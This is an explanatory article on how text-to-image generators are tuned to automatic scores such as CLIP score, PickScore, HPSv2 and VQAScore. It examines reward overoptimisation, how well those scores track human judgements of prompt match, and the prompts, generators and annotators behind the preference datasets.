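# Overfitting of text-to-image models to single metrics and narrow preference data

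## How image generators are tuned and scored

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers usually train one on a very large collection of captioned images, then tune it to score higher on an automatic measure, such as how closely a picture matches its prompt or how likely people are to prefer it to another. The measure only approximates what people want from a picture, so with enough tuning the score can keep rising while the pictures get worse. If the measure is built from one group's choices, tuning also shifts the model's pictures toward that group's tastes.

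Most current generators use diffusion or flow matching, which both turn random noise into an image in small steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes flow matching using a straight line from a noise image x₀ to a real image x₁. The point a fraction t of the way along this line is (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. During training, the network receives such a point and the image's caption, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real image. To make a new image, a program starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions from t = 0 to t = 1, giving the network the prompt at every step. Similarly, a diffusion model predicts the noise mixed into an image, and the program removes that noise over dozens of steps.

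Neither procedure measures whether a picture is good. The network learns to imitate its training images, which are noisy and differ from what users later ask for, as *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper lists the familiar results: the wrong number of objects, duplicated limbs, unappealing styles and harmful content. It argues that better architectures and training data alone will not easily fix these problems. The second stage therefore starts from a finished generator (the base model) and trains it to increase a chosen score (the reward).

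### Scores for prompt match and for beauty

The simplest score comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each text had one right image and 32,767 wrong ones. The CLIP score of an image x for a prompt p is that same cosine:

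CLIP score(x, p) = E_img(x) · E_txt(p) / (‖E_img(x)‖ ‖E_txt(p)‖)

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) made this into a metric, though for judging captions of existing images rather than generated images. They observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, so they set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1. Other work reports the bare cosine or the cosine times 100, so the same measurement can appear as a CLIP score of 0.27, 0.675 or 27.

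CLIP is good at checking whether a picture contains the right things but poor at checking how they relate. For example, its text network tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*). This may be because CLIP is trained to pick one caption out of thousands of unrelated ones, which seldom requires attention to word order. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can correctly match two images with two captions, CLIP scores 7.8 on the strictest measure, compared with 16.7 for guessing and 85.5 for people.

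Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a replacement. The score is the probability that a network trained to answer questions about images says "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the text of the prompt. Their own version, CLIP-FlanT5, was trained on public sets of questions and answers about images, which included no human preferences. VQAScore is meant to measure prompt alignment, or how faithfully an image shows what the prompt asks for, and not beauty.

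The aesthetic score depends only on the image, not on the prompt. LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B collection of web images, fitted the scoring model to human ratings, including ratings from 1 to 10 of about 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. The model is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image embedding. LAION also tried larger networks, which had slightly lower prediction error, but kept the linear model because its top-ranked images looked best "in our subjective view".

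### Scores learned from human choices

A preference model learns from comparisons. People look at two images made from the same prompt and pick one, and a network learns to give the chosen image the higher number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two images for the same prompt, then

P(image 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

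If the first image scores 2.3 and the second 1.3, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose the first image 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. In this example, that loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first image and 1.31 if they picked the second, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

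The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every image for one prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons determine the images' relative scores but not the general level of scores for each prompt. This is easy to forget when reading a table of average scores.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore in this way on choices that users made in a web application, starting from CLIP-H, a larger version of CLIP. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained HPSv2 in much the same way on the choices of hired annotators. Both groups write the probability as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is another form of the Bradley-Terry formula. In training, Wu and colleagues divide the cosine by a learned constant, but the published HPSv2 scores are the cosine times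 100, so a published difference of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of 73% only if that constant is 0.01. Published differences are also small. On the HPSv2 photo prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 27.27 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.46.

A reward model can overfit before anyone uses it to tune a generator. ImageReward, the preference model of Xu and colleagues, uses BLIP, a network trained on images and text. ImageReward quickly overfitted to its training comparisons, and they had to freeze some of its layers to limit this.

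Two later models predict more than a single number. MPS, introduced in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives separate scores for aesthetics, detail, prompt match and overall preference. For each score, it masks the prompt words that have little to do with that quality. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and accounts for disagreement among annotators by predicting a mean and a spread for each score. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over that spread pulls the prediction towards 50% when the spread is wide.

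| Score | Trained on | Built on | Takes the prompt as input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 400 million web images with their texts; no human ratings | CLIP | Yes |
| Aesthetic score | Human ratings of photographs, generated images and logos | One linear layer on CLIP-L | No |
| PickScore | 583,747 choices by users of a web application | CLIP-H | Yes |
| HPSv2 | 645,090 choices by hired annotators (798,090 with the test set) | CLIP-H | Yes |
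| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | Qwen2-VL | Yes |
| ImageReward | Comparisons by hired annotators (136,892 with the test set) | BLIP | Yes |
| MPS | 898,315 image pairs, rated on four qualities (918,315 with validation and test sets) | CLIP-H with an added attention layer | Yes |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | About 665,000 public examples of questions and answers about images | CLIP's image network and the FlanT5 language model | Yes, as a question |

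As the third column shows, six of the eight scores contain at least CLIP's image network, so several of them are likely to miss whatever that network fails to register. This matters when a developer tunes on one score and checks the result with a held-out score, one not used in the tuning. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned copies of the same kind of network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

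### Three ways to tune a generator

The most direct method follows the gradient of the reward. A preference model is a differentiable function of the image, so one can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score, and from that how to change each of the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues used this approach in Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). The generator runs from noise to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 of 40 without tracking gradients. It then takes one more step with gradients and predicts the finished image, and ReFL updates the weights using that image's score. They started late because every image predicted before step 15 scored badly, and ImageReward's scores separated good outcomes from poor ones only after about step 30. Using the last step alone made training unstable. To slow overfitting, they also mixed in the original training objective. DRaFT also uses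 the reward's gradient, sending it back through all of the sampling steps or only the last few.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, including an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The generator makes some images, the reward scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more probable and the others less so. DDPO brought this to diffusion models, with the aesthetic score as one of its rewards. Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues call the first successful use of GRPO in visual generation, compares images within a group made from the same prompt. Each image's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four images that score 20, 21, 22 and 25 have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of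 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.05 would give nearly the same advantages because the division removes the scale, so a trivial difference can change the model as much as a large one. Flow models follow a deterministic path from noise to image, which leaves nothing to explore, so Flow-GRPO adds a little random noise at each step.

Direct preference optimisation trains the generator directly on human choices, without a separate reward network. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but defines r as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the image's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the base model. If r is 2 for the chosen image and 1 for the rejected one, the formula again gives 73%, and further training widens the gap. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute for a diffusion model,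 so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both images and compares how well the tuned model and the base model predict that noise. The loss falls when the tuned model has improved on the base model more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. The generator has no reward network to exploit, but the pairs become the only source of information about what people prefer. They are usually fixed before training, so nobody compares the new kinds of image that the tuned model comes to produce.

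### Overoptimisation, and two meanings of "alignment"

Tuning can go too far with any of these methods. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective. Overoptimisation, another name for it, means raising a reward past the point where real quality improves. Unlike a model that is overfitted in the ordinary sense, which does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, an overoptimised generator may score very well on both. Its score no longer tracks quality, so testing it on more prompts with the same scoring method will not reveal the problem.

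Some researchers suspect that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the slope of the reward directly. Hong and colleagues mention this hypothesis, but their own reinforcement learning experiments produced reward hacking with every reward they tried. Many developers add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the tuned model's output moves away from the base model's.

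The word "alignment" can be confusing because the literature uses it in two senses. Prompt alignment is the match between image and text. Alignment with human preference is broader. Xu and colleagues list the match with the text as one part of it, along with sound anatomy, attractive style and harmless content. Wu and colleagues' annotators had to weigh the match with the prompt against visual appeal when they ranked images, and the two can conflict. Zhang and colleagues show a pair of images for a prompt that calls for two boats on a river, and the more beautiful image follows the prompt less well.

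In their data, the CLIP score agreed with annotators 82.7% of the time when they judged only which of two images matched the prompt better, but 63.7% of the time when they judged which image was better overall. Random guessing would agree about half the time.

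## Where CLIP scores and human preference disagree

The gap between 82.7% and 63.7% probably has two causes. One is that people trade prompt match against other qualities, so a faithful picture often loses to a more attractive one, as with the pictures of two boats. The other is that CLIP measures the match badly. It disagreed with the annotators about one time in six even when they judged only the match. The cause matters to a developer choosing a score, because a better measure of prompt match would fix CLIP's errors, but someone would still have to decide how much match to give up for looks.

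### Testing scores on prompt match alone

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces TIA2, a benchmark that comes close to measuring only how well an image matches its prompt. Of its 550 prompts, 100 are a mixture from existing collections, such as "A 1960s poster warning against climate change", 150 ask for between one and six objects of a single kind, and 300 ask for two different objects together, such as a deer and a truck. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in total. Three people labelled each image good or bad, and the majority label was used. They were instructed to judge the match with the prompt first, and to count poor image quality only where it affected the match.

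By this standard, only 41.6% of the generator's images were good. Within the mixed set, the share was 91% for prompts about colours, 14% for prompts about spatial relations and 0.4% for prompts that asked for written text.

Kim and colleagues then measured how well several scores separate the good images from the bad ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated it for each prompt and averaged the results, leaving out prompts whose images all had the same label.

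| Score | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

If one image shows the right number of dogs and another the wrong number, CLIP scores the correct image higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The preference models ImageReward and PickScore do better on all three sets, even though they learned from choices in which beauty also counted, while CLIP learned only to match images with texts. On these images, at least, replacing CLIP with a preference model improves the measurement of prompt match.

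Some of the gap may come from network size rather than preference data. Kim and colleagues used a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), whereas PickScore starts from the much larger CLIP-H. Training on human choices probably helped PickScore, since BLIP-2, which like CLIP had no such training, did no better than CLIP overall. But the experiment does not separate the effect of this training from that of network size.

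The preference models also make plain mistakes. For "a book and a teddy bear", Kim and colleagues show a good and a bad image for which all four scores are higher on the bad one. For "an apple and a deer", CLIP scores the good image higher (0.379 against 0.360), but ImageReward scores the bad one much higher (1.453 against 0.800). Errors among the highest-scoring images matter most, because tuning moves a generator towards whatever scores highest. On the counting prompts, average precision over the top five images, which is high when those images are good, is 0.622 for CLIP, 0.611 for ImageReward and 0.711 for PickScore. ImageReward's advantage over CLIP in counting therefore disappears among the images that tuning would favour. TextNorm, the correction that Kim and colleagues propose, compares an image's score for its prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts.

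PickScore did worse in a later comparison. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) correlated twelve scores with human ratings of prompt match on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with eight categories of prompt. ImageReward correlated with the ratings more strongly than CLIP did in all eight categories. PickScore beat CLIP only for counting (0.337 against 0.223) and trailed it in the other seven. One possible reason is that training on pairs does not determine the general level of scores for each prompt, while a correlation over a whole category may compare images of different prompts. But this cannot be the full explanation, because ImageReward has the same weakness in principle and still did well. Preference training can improve how well a score measures prompt match, but it does not do so reliably.

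### The argument that CLIP marks down detail

TIA2's images come from a generator that often missed the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that CLIP fails in a different way on stronger generators. They claim that when a detailed image is paired with a simple prompt, CLIP lowers the score for whatever the prompt leaves out, including the light, texture and atmosphere that people enjoy.

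They split the information in an image v into a part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the remaining visual detail, written I(v|t). They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · (I(v;t) + I(v|t)))

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image that shares 8 of them and adds 8 units of detail scores 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 27 matches the prompt better but scores lower, at 9/√(10 × 36), or 0.47.

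Under the formula, the score falls whenever the image's total information grows by more than the square of the factor by which the shared part grows. Going from 8 shared units to 9 is a factor of 1.125, whose square is about 1.27, so the total can grow from 16 units to 20.25 before the score falls. That leaves room for 11.25 units of extra detail, and the richer image scores lower because it has 27. Once an image shares all 10 units, any extra detail lowers the score, so the highest-scoring image would contain nothing that the prompt doesn't mention. With 10 units of extra detail, such an image scores 0.71, and with 30 it scores 0.50.

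This argument is a heuristic, because a cosine is not a ratio of amounts of information and Ba and colleagues do not derive one from the other. The cosine ignores the length of the embedding, so extra detail can lower the score only if it turns the image's embedding away from the text's. The argument is also in tension with their claim that CLIP's training keeps only the image information that helps to match texts, because if the network discarded every unmentioned detail, those details could not affect the score. But captions on the web mention backgrounds, lighting and styles, so CLIP probably registers many such details, and a picture full of them may end up closer to a longer caption than to a short prompt. The effect is therefore plausible, but its size has to be measured.

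Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts, used language models to write versions with more detail and style, and generated images from both versions with six generators. Each cell in the table gives the average for the short prompts, followed by the average for the refined ones.

| Generator | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
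| SDXL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.03 → 22.01 | 6.56 → 6.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.356 → 0.334 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 21.95 → 21.85 | 6.40 → 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 → 0.335 | 0.974 → 0.893 | 21.74 → 21.66 | 6.44 → 6.69 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

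Every time, the aesthetic score rose and the three scores that take the prompt as input fell. But some of the drops were very small. PickScore's drop of 0.06 on SDXL corresponds to a preference of about 52 to 48, assuming the published scores use the same scale as the training formula.

The pattern across generators also fits the theory poorly. If CLIP penalised the rich detail of strong generators, scores should fall most for the strongest ones. Instead, they fall most for SDXL (0.029) and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.027), while FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, loses only 0.007. A simpler explanation for the older models is that their images stray from the original subject when the prompt gets longer, in which case a lower CLIP score is correct. Ba and colleagues reply that their refined prompts introduced no irrelevant subjects or style words, but that doesn't guarantee that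 Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew everything in those prompts.

I find stronger support for their suspicion of CLIP in the short-prompt scores. FLUX.1-dev has a lower CLIP score than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a much lower one than SDXL. But Ba and colleagues list FLUX.1-dev at 0.66 and SDXL at 0.55 on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions.

The newer model appears to follow prompts better despite its lower CLIP score, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. GenEval does not measure beauty, so this is a disagreement between two measures of prompt match and does not involve human taste.

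### Testing the proposed replacements

Ba and colleagues designed two scores to remove the penalty. The ICT score ("image-contained text") is meant to measure the share of the prompt's information that the image contains, I(v;t)/I(t). In the worked example, the plain image scores 0.8 and the richer one 0.9, which is the right order. The HP score ("high preference") uses only the image and is meant to measure its visual quality. ICT-HP is the product of the two.

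Nobody can measure these amounts of information directly, so Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H on rule-based labels. Each training example has three images. Two come from Pick-a-Pic, the collection behind PickScore, where a user chose one and rejected the other. The third is a detailed image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a refined version of the prompt. For the ICT score, the detailed image always gets a label of 1. The chosen image's label is its CLIP score divided by a threshold, capped at 1. The rejected image's label follows the same rule but can't exceed the chosen image's label. They trained the HP score to rank the detailed image first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

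The next table gives the percentage of test pairs that each score puts in the intended order.

| Score | Chosen over rejected | Detailed over chosen | Detailed over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Aesthetic score | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 | 100 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 |
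| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the three columns, ICT-HP gets 88.8% and PickScore 79.0%, which is the basis for the claimed improvement of nearly ten points. But only the "chosen over rejected" column is based on choices people made. The labels define the detailed image as the best one, and Ba and colleagues report no human ranking of it against the others. Experts checked 1,000 random items and found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the requirements, but this doesn't show that people preferred the detailed images.

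People might well prefer the other image if asked, but it differs from the chosen image in both generator and prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether detail or a better generator made the difference. A network that only recognised the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would also get 100%.

CLIP's result is also consistent with having no bias against detailed images. If the chosen image and the detailed image both show what the prompt asks for, a pure measure of prompt match should favour each about half the time, and CLIP's 52.8% is close to that. This is a poor result for a measure of preference, but it does not show that CLIP systematically gives the detailed image a lower score. Ba and colleagues say PickScore has the same bias, but it scored the detailed image higher in three cases out of four.

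On the pairs that people labelled, ICT-HP scores 66.4%, well below PickScore's 74.8%. PickScore has an advantage because it was trained on the same collection, but HPSv2 was not and still scored slightly higher than ICT-HP. The labelling rule may explain why ICT barely improves on CLIP. When CLIP scores the rejected image above the chosen one, the rule gives both the same label, so the network is not trained on which one the user preferred. The rule's labels put only 62.8% of the human-labelled pairs in the right order.

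The new scores were more convincing as rewards. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each one and asked ten annotators to compare images for 300 prompts on both prompt match and visual appeal. The model tuned on HP beat the base model in 70.9% of comparisons, and the model tuned on ICT beat it in 56.2%. A model tuned on the CLIP score collapsed. HP does not use the prompt, so the annotators saw more improvement from tuning on appearance than from tuning on ICT's version of prompt match. This is better evidence than the accuracy table that a strong generator that already follows most prompts can still gain a good deal in human preference.

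### When the two aims agree

Prompt match and human preference agree when the generator often misses the prompt, because selecting for a better match then removes pictures that people would reject anyway. Most of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images in TIA2 missed the prompt, and a picture without the requested deer is likely to disappoint by any standard.

CLIP scores and human preference start to disagree when the competing images all show what the prompt asks for. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo scores 99% on GenEval's single-object prompts and 87% on its two-object prompts. When two pictures both correctly show a dog, people choose between them on light, composition and detail. Raising a literal measure of prompt match further can't make an image much more likely to be chosen, and if Ba and colleagues are right about detail, it will favour the plainer picture.

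Even a strong generator has not reached this point on every prompt. The same model scores 69% on counting, 55% on giving each object its own colour and only 25% on positioning objects. Improving the match may therefore still help with both aims when users ask for diagrams or product layouts, but may not when they ask for portraits. Measuring how often the base model satisfies its users' actual prompts would help a developer decide whether prompt match still matters.

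There is little sign that beauty and prompt match are opposed in general. In Kasaei and colleagues' data, aesthetic scores correlated weakly and positively with human ratings of prompt match, from 0.04 to 0.20 across the eight categories. Much of the apparent conflict between CLIP scores and human preference therefore probably comes from CLIP's errors and from qualities CLIP was never meant to measure.

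Some of the disagreement is real, however. One of Ba and colleagues' test prompts asks for a "single green triangle, minimalist geometric element". A beautiful background would be a mistake here, but a score computed from the image alone can't detect it. Users welcome extra detail when the prompt leaves the choice open but not when they want something plain, and a short prompt often doesn't show which is the case.

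### What question-answering scores change

In principle, VQAScore avoids the penalty in Ba and colleagues' formula, because the right answer to its question is "Yes" whenever a picture shows what the prompt asks for, regardless of what else the picture contains. Ba and colleagues did not include VQAScore in their comparison, so whether it scores detailed images fairly in practice is an open question.

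Kasaei and colleagues tested VQAScore and CLIP against human ratings of prompt match. VQAScore correlated with the ratings more strongly than CLIP did in all eight categories. The gap was large for complex prompts (0.638 against 0.276) and counting (0.473 against 0.223), but small for three-dimensional spatial relations (0.339 against 0.315). VQAScore was among the best three scores in six categories, and CLIP in none.

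Question-based metrics did not always perform best. ImageReward did better than VQAScore on shapes (0.520 against 0.405), and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, did better on non-spatial relations between objects (0.535 against 0.495). TIFA, which asks several questions about each prompt, had the highest correlation for counting (0.526). The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from methods of the same period, so these results mostly apply to generators that still make many mistakes.

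In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, in which a model fills a masked part of an image according to a prompt. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt. For each metric, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as preferred and rejected images, and tuned the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. A usable score should rise when a model is trained on pairs chosen by that score. With FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 rose from 27.476 to 27.605 on one benchmark, but VQAScore fell from 9.081 to 9.075 and the CLIP score from 26.244 to 26.233. Yuan and colleagues concluded that VQAScore and the CLIP score are unreliable evaluators and dropped both from the rest of their analysis.

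That conclusion seems too strong for VQAScore. The changes are tiny, and everything outside the mask stays fixed, so the 16 candidates may have matched their prompts almost equally well. A VQAScore of 9.08 is apparently a probability multiplied by ten, which would mean that the untuned model already averaged a 91% chance of "Yes" and had little room to improve. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates may have differed mainly by noise. The experiment does show that VQAScore is a weak guide for choosing between images that already satisfy the prompt. Preference models were still useful for this. GPT-4 scored the results of another inpainting model, BrushNet, out of 100 for appearance, structure and prompt match. Tuning on PickScore's choices raised the average from 79.4 to 82.7, while tuning on VQAScore's choices lowered it to 78.9.

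A sensible approach is to use a question-answering score to find images that miss the prompt and a preference model to rank the rest. The CLIP score is still useful for comparison with older results and for catching gross failures, but it is poor for ranking strong generators or checking the number of objects in an image.

The choice of preference model also affects how much detail the tuned generator adds. Yuan and colleagues found that tuning with HPSv2 led to bright, vivid and intricate pictures, while tuning with PickScore led to darker, simpler and more muted ones. GPT-4 gave intricate pictures higher ratings for composition. Its average composition rating for BrushNet was 83.0 after tuning with HPSv2 and 75.0 after tuning with PickScore. With FLUX.1 Fill, the difference was only about one point.

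## Checking what a preference dataset covers

HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP-H, so the different looks they give a tuned generator probably come from their training data. Before training on such data, a developer can check where the prompts came from, which generators made the images, who chose between them, and which people or labels the collectors excluded.

The table covers six datasets. HPD stands for Human Preference Dataset. HPSv2 and HPSv3 were trained on its second and third versions, ImageReward on ImageRewardDB, and MPS on MHP.

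| Dataset | Prompts | Images | Who chose | Choices | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | About 25,000, from Discord users | Stable Diffusion | Discord users, picking the best of a group | About 25,000 | — |
| ImageRewardDB | About 9,000, from DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB | Hired annotators | About 137,000 | — |
| Pick-a-Pic | 37,523, from users of a web application | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, versions of SDXL | 4,375 of those users | 583,747 | Banned users; prompts with listed sexual phrases |
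| HPD v2 | 107,515 in training, from DiffusionDB (rewritten by ChatGPT) and COCO Captions | Nine generators (four in training) and photographs | 57 contractors | 798,090 | 39% of applicants |
| MHP | 66,389, from PromptHero, DiffusionDB, a design platform and GPT-4 | Nine generators (six in training) | 198 crowd workers | 918,315 pairs, three people each | People who often disagreed with the majority; labels that inspectors rejected |
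| HPD v3 | Captions of photographs, and prompts from HPD v2, JourneyDB and Midjourney | 16 generators and 57,759 photographs | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users | 1.17 million | People who missed more than 4 of 20 test pairs; pairs without a clear winner |

DiffusionDB contains prompts that Stable Diffusion users wrote and the images they generated. COCO Captions contains descriptions of ordinary photographs, and JourneyDB contains prompts and images from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

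The rows for HPD v1 and ImageRewardDB follow a summary by Wu and colleagues, which does not cover exclusions. The other rows use each dataset's own paper, because later comparisons mix up the figures. For example, Zhang and colleagues list 98,807 as the number of ratings in HPD v1, but it is the number of images. Even the HPSv2 abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, while the groups described in the paper add up to 433,760 individual images.

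The number of choices can also mislead. In HPD v2's training set, one person ranked four images for each prompt, and each ranking counts as six pairwise choices, so the 645,090 choices come from 107,515 rankings. In Pick-a-Pic, the preferred image stays on the screen and a new one replaces the loser, so a single good image can win many comparisons in a row.

### Prompts

Repeated prompts are easy to count, and a few of them can make up much of a dataset. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the unique prompts in Pick-a-Pic occur more than 50 times each and together account for 34.9% of the examples. At those rates, about 1,760 prompts in the version in the table supply some 204,000 examples, or roughly 115 each, while the others average fewer than 11.

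When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its prompt, so a prompt with 115 examples counted about as much as one with 10. A developer who uses the same pairs directly, for example in direct preference optimisation, has to add this weighting. In HPD v3, no prompt has more than 50 images.

Prompts also reflect the habits of the community that wrote them. HPD v1 and ImageRewardDB use prompts from Discord channels, which Wu and colleagues describe as strongly biased towards certain styles. About 15.0% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of a site where artists show their work. Some prompts contradict themselves, such as one that asks for the goddess Isis as both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism.

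For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such modifiers and rewrite each DiffusionDB prompt as one plain sentence. The rewritten Isis prompt no longer specifies a style. Annotators can judge images against a plain sentence more easily, but the rewriting removes part of what the user wanted, so the dataset has less evidence of how well images follow a requested style. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts leave out logos and graphic design, which people judge by different standards.

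Two later groups chose different mixes of subjects. Zhang and colleagues sorted the prompts for their dataset, MHP, into seven categories and had GPT-4 write more for the rare ones, so that all seven were about equally common. Ma and colleagues instead matched the shares of 12 categories to those in JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney images and prompts. Matching JourneyDB suits a developer whose users ask for the same things as Midjourney's. MHP covers rare subjects better, but partly with prompts that no user wrote.

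### Generators

All of Pick-a-Pic's images come from Stable Diffusion models and their variants, such as Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPD v2 is more varied, and its training set includes images from DALL·E 2 and CogView2 as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Even when a dataset includes many generators, a few sources can supply a large share of its images. KOLORS, an internal model for designers, made 35% of MHP's images. HPD v3 includes newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, but about 30% of its images come from HPD v2 and another 30% from Midjourney.

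Which images are paired also matters. In HPD v2, every pair compares two different sources, so a network can get many choices right by recognising the better generator. That doesn't help in tuning, which compares images that one generator made from the same prompt. About 20% of MHP's pairs, and some of Pick-a-Pic's, are also made by one generator from the same prompt.

HPD v3 adds photographs to show what very good images look like. People compared these photographs with generated images, whereas Ba and colleagues used a rule to label their detailed images as best. But Ma and colleagues first used an aesthetic model to select the photographs from about 5 million candidates. They trained their own model, on 20,000 annotated images, because the usual open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings.

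### Annotators and their instructions

Pick-a-Pic's users judged images made from their own prompts, so they knew what they had wanted, including anything they had left out of the prompt. Hired annotators know only what the prompt says. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, and these predictions scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for a random classifier (the scoring gives half a point for some ties). However, nothing is known about the users' ages or backgrounds, since they came through social media and signed in with a Gmail or Discord account.

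HPD v2's annotators are better documented, but there were only 57 of them. Fifty were 35 or younger, and none had specialist training in art. Their guidelines include a warning that machine translation may garble names in the prompts, which suggests that many of them did not read the prompts in English. Of HPD v3's annotators, 56% were women and 88.95% were between 18 and 40. The largest age group, 21 to 30, made up 38.65%.

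The instructions given to annotators matter as much as who the annotators are. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank an image with better looks and fidelity above one that matched the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when two images looked about equally good. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", an example in the guidelines ranked a well-made cat with elf ears above a badly distorted one. Ma and colleagues likewise told annotators "do not only consider the text and image correlation". So when HPSv2 or HPSv3 gives a beautiful but inaccurate picture a high score, the score may reflect a rule that the annotators had to follow. A developer who needs accurate diagrams would want different instructions, or separate ratings for each quality, as in MHP.

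### What filtering removes

HPD v3 has the strictest rules for discarding labels. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs and reached 80% convergence. Each annotator candidate then had to correctly label at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test keeps out careless people.

The test also excludes many people whose tastes differ from the artists'. Someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would pass about 24% of the time, and someone who agrees on 80% would pass about 63% of the time. If 80% convergence means that each artist sided with the majority on 80% of the pairs, they would each have more than a one-in-three chance of failing the test.

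Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and kept only pairs with a confidence of at least 95% for training. In one example, eight of nine people (89%) agreed and the confidence was 98%, so the confidence is not the share of votes. The Midjourney labels went through neither check, because they are choices that users had already made on Discord.

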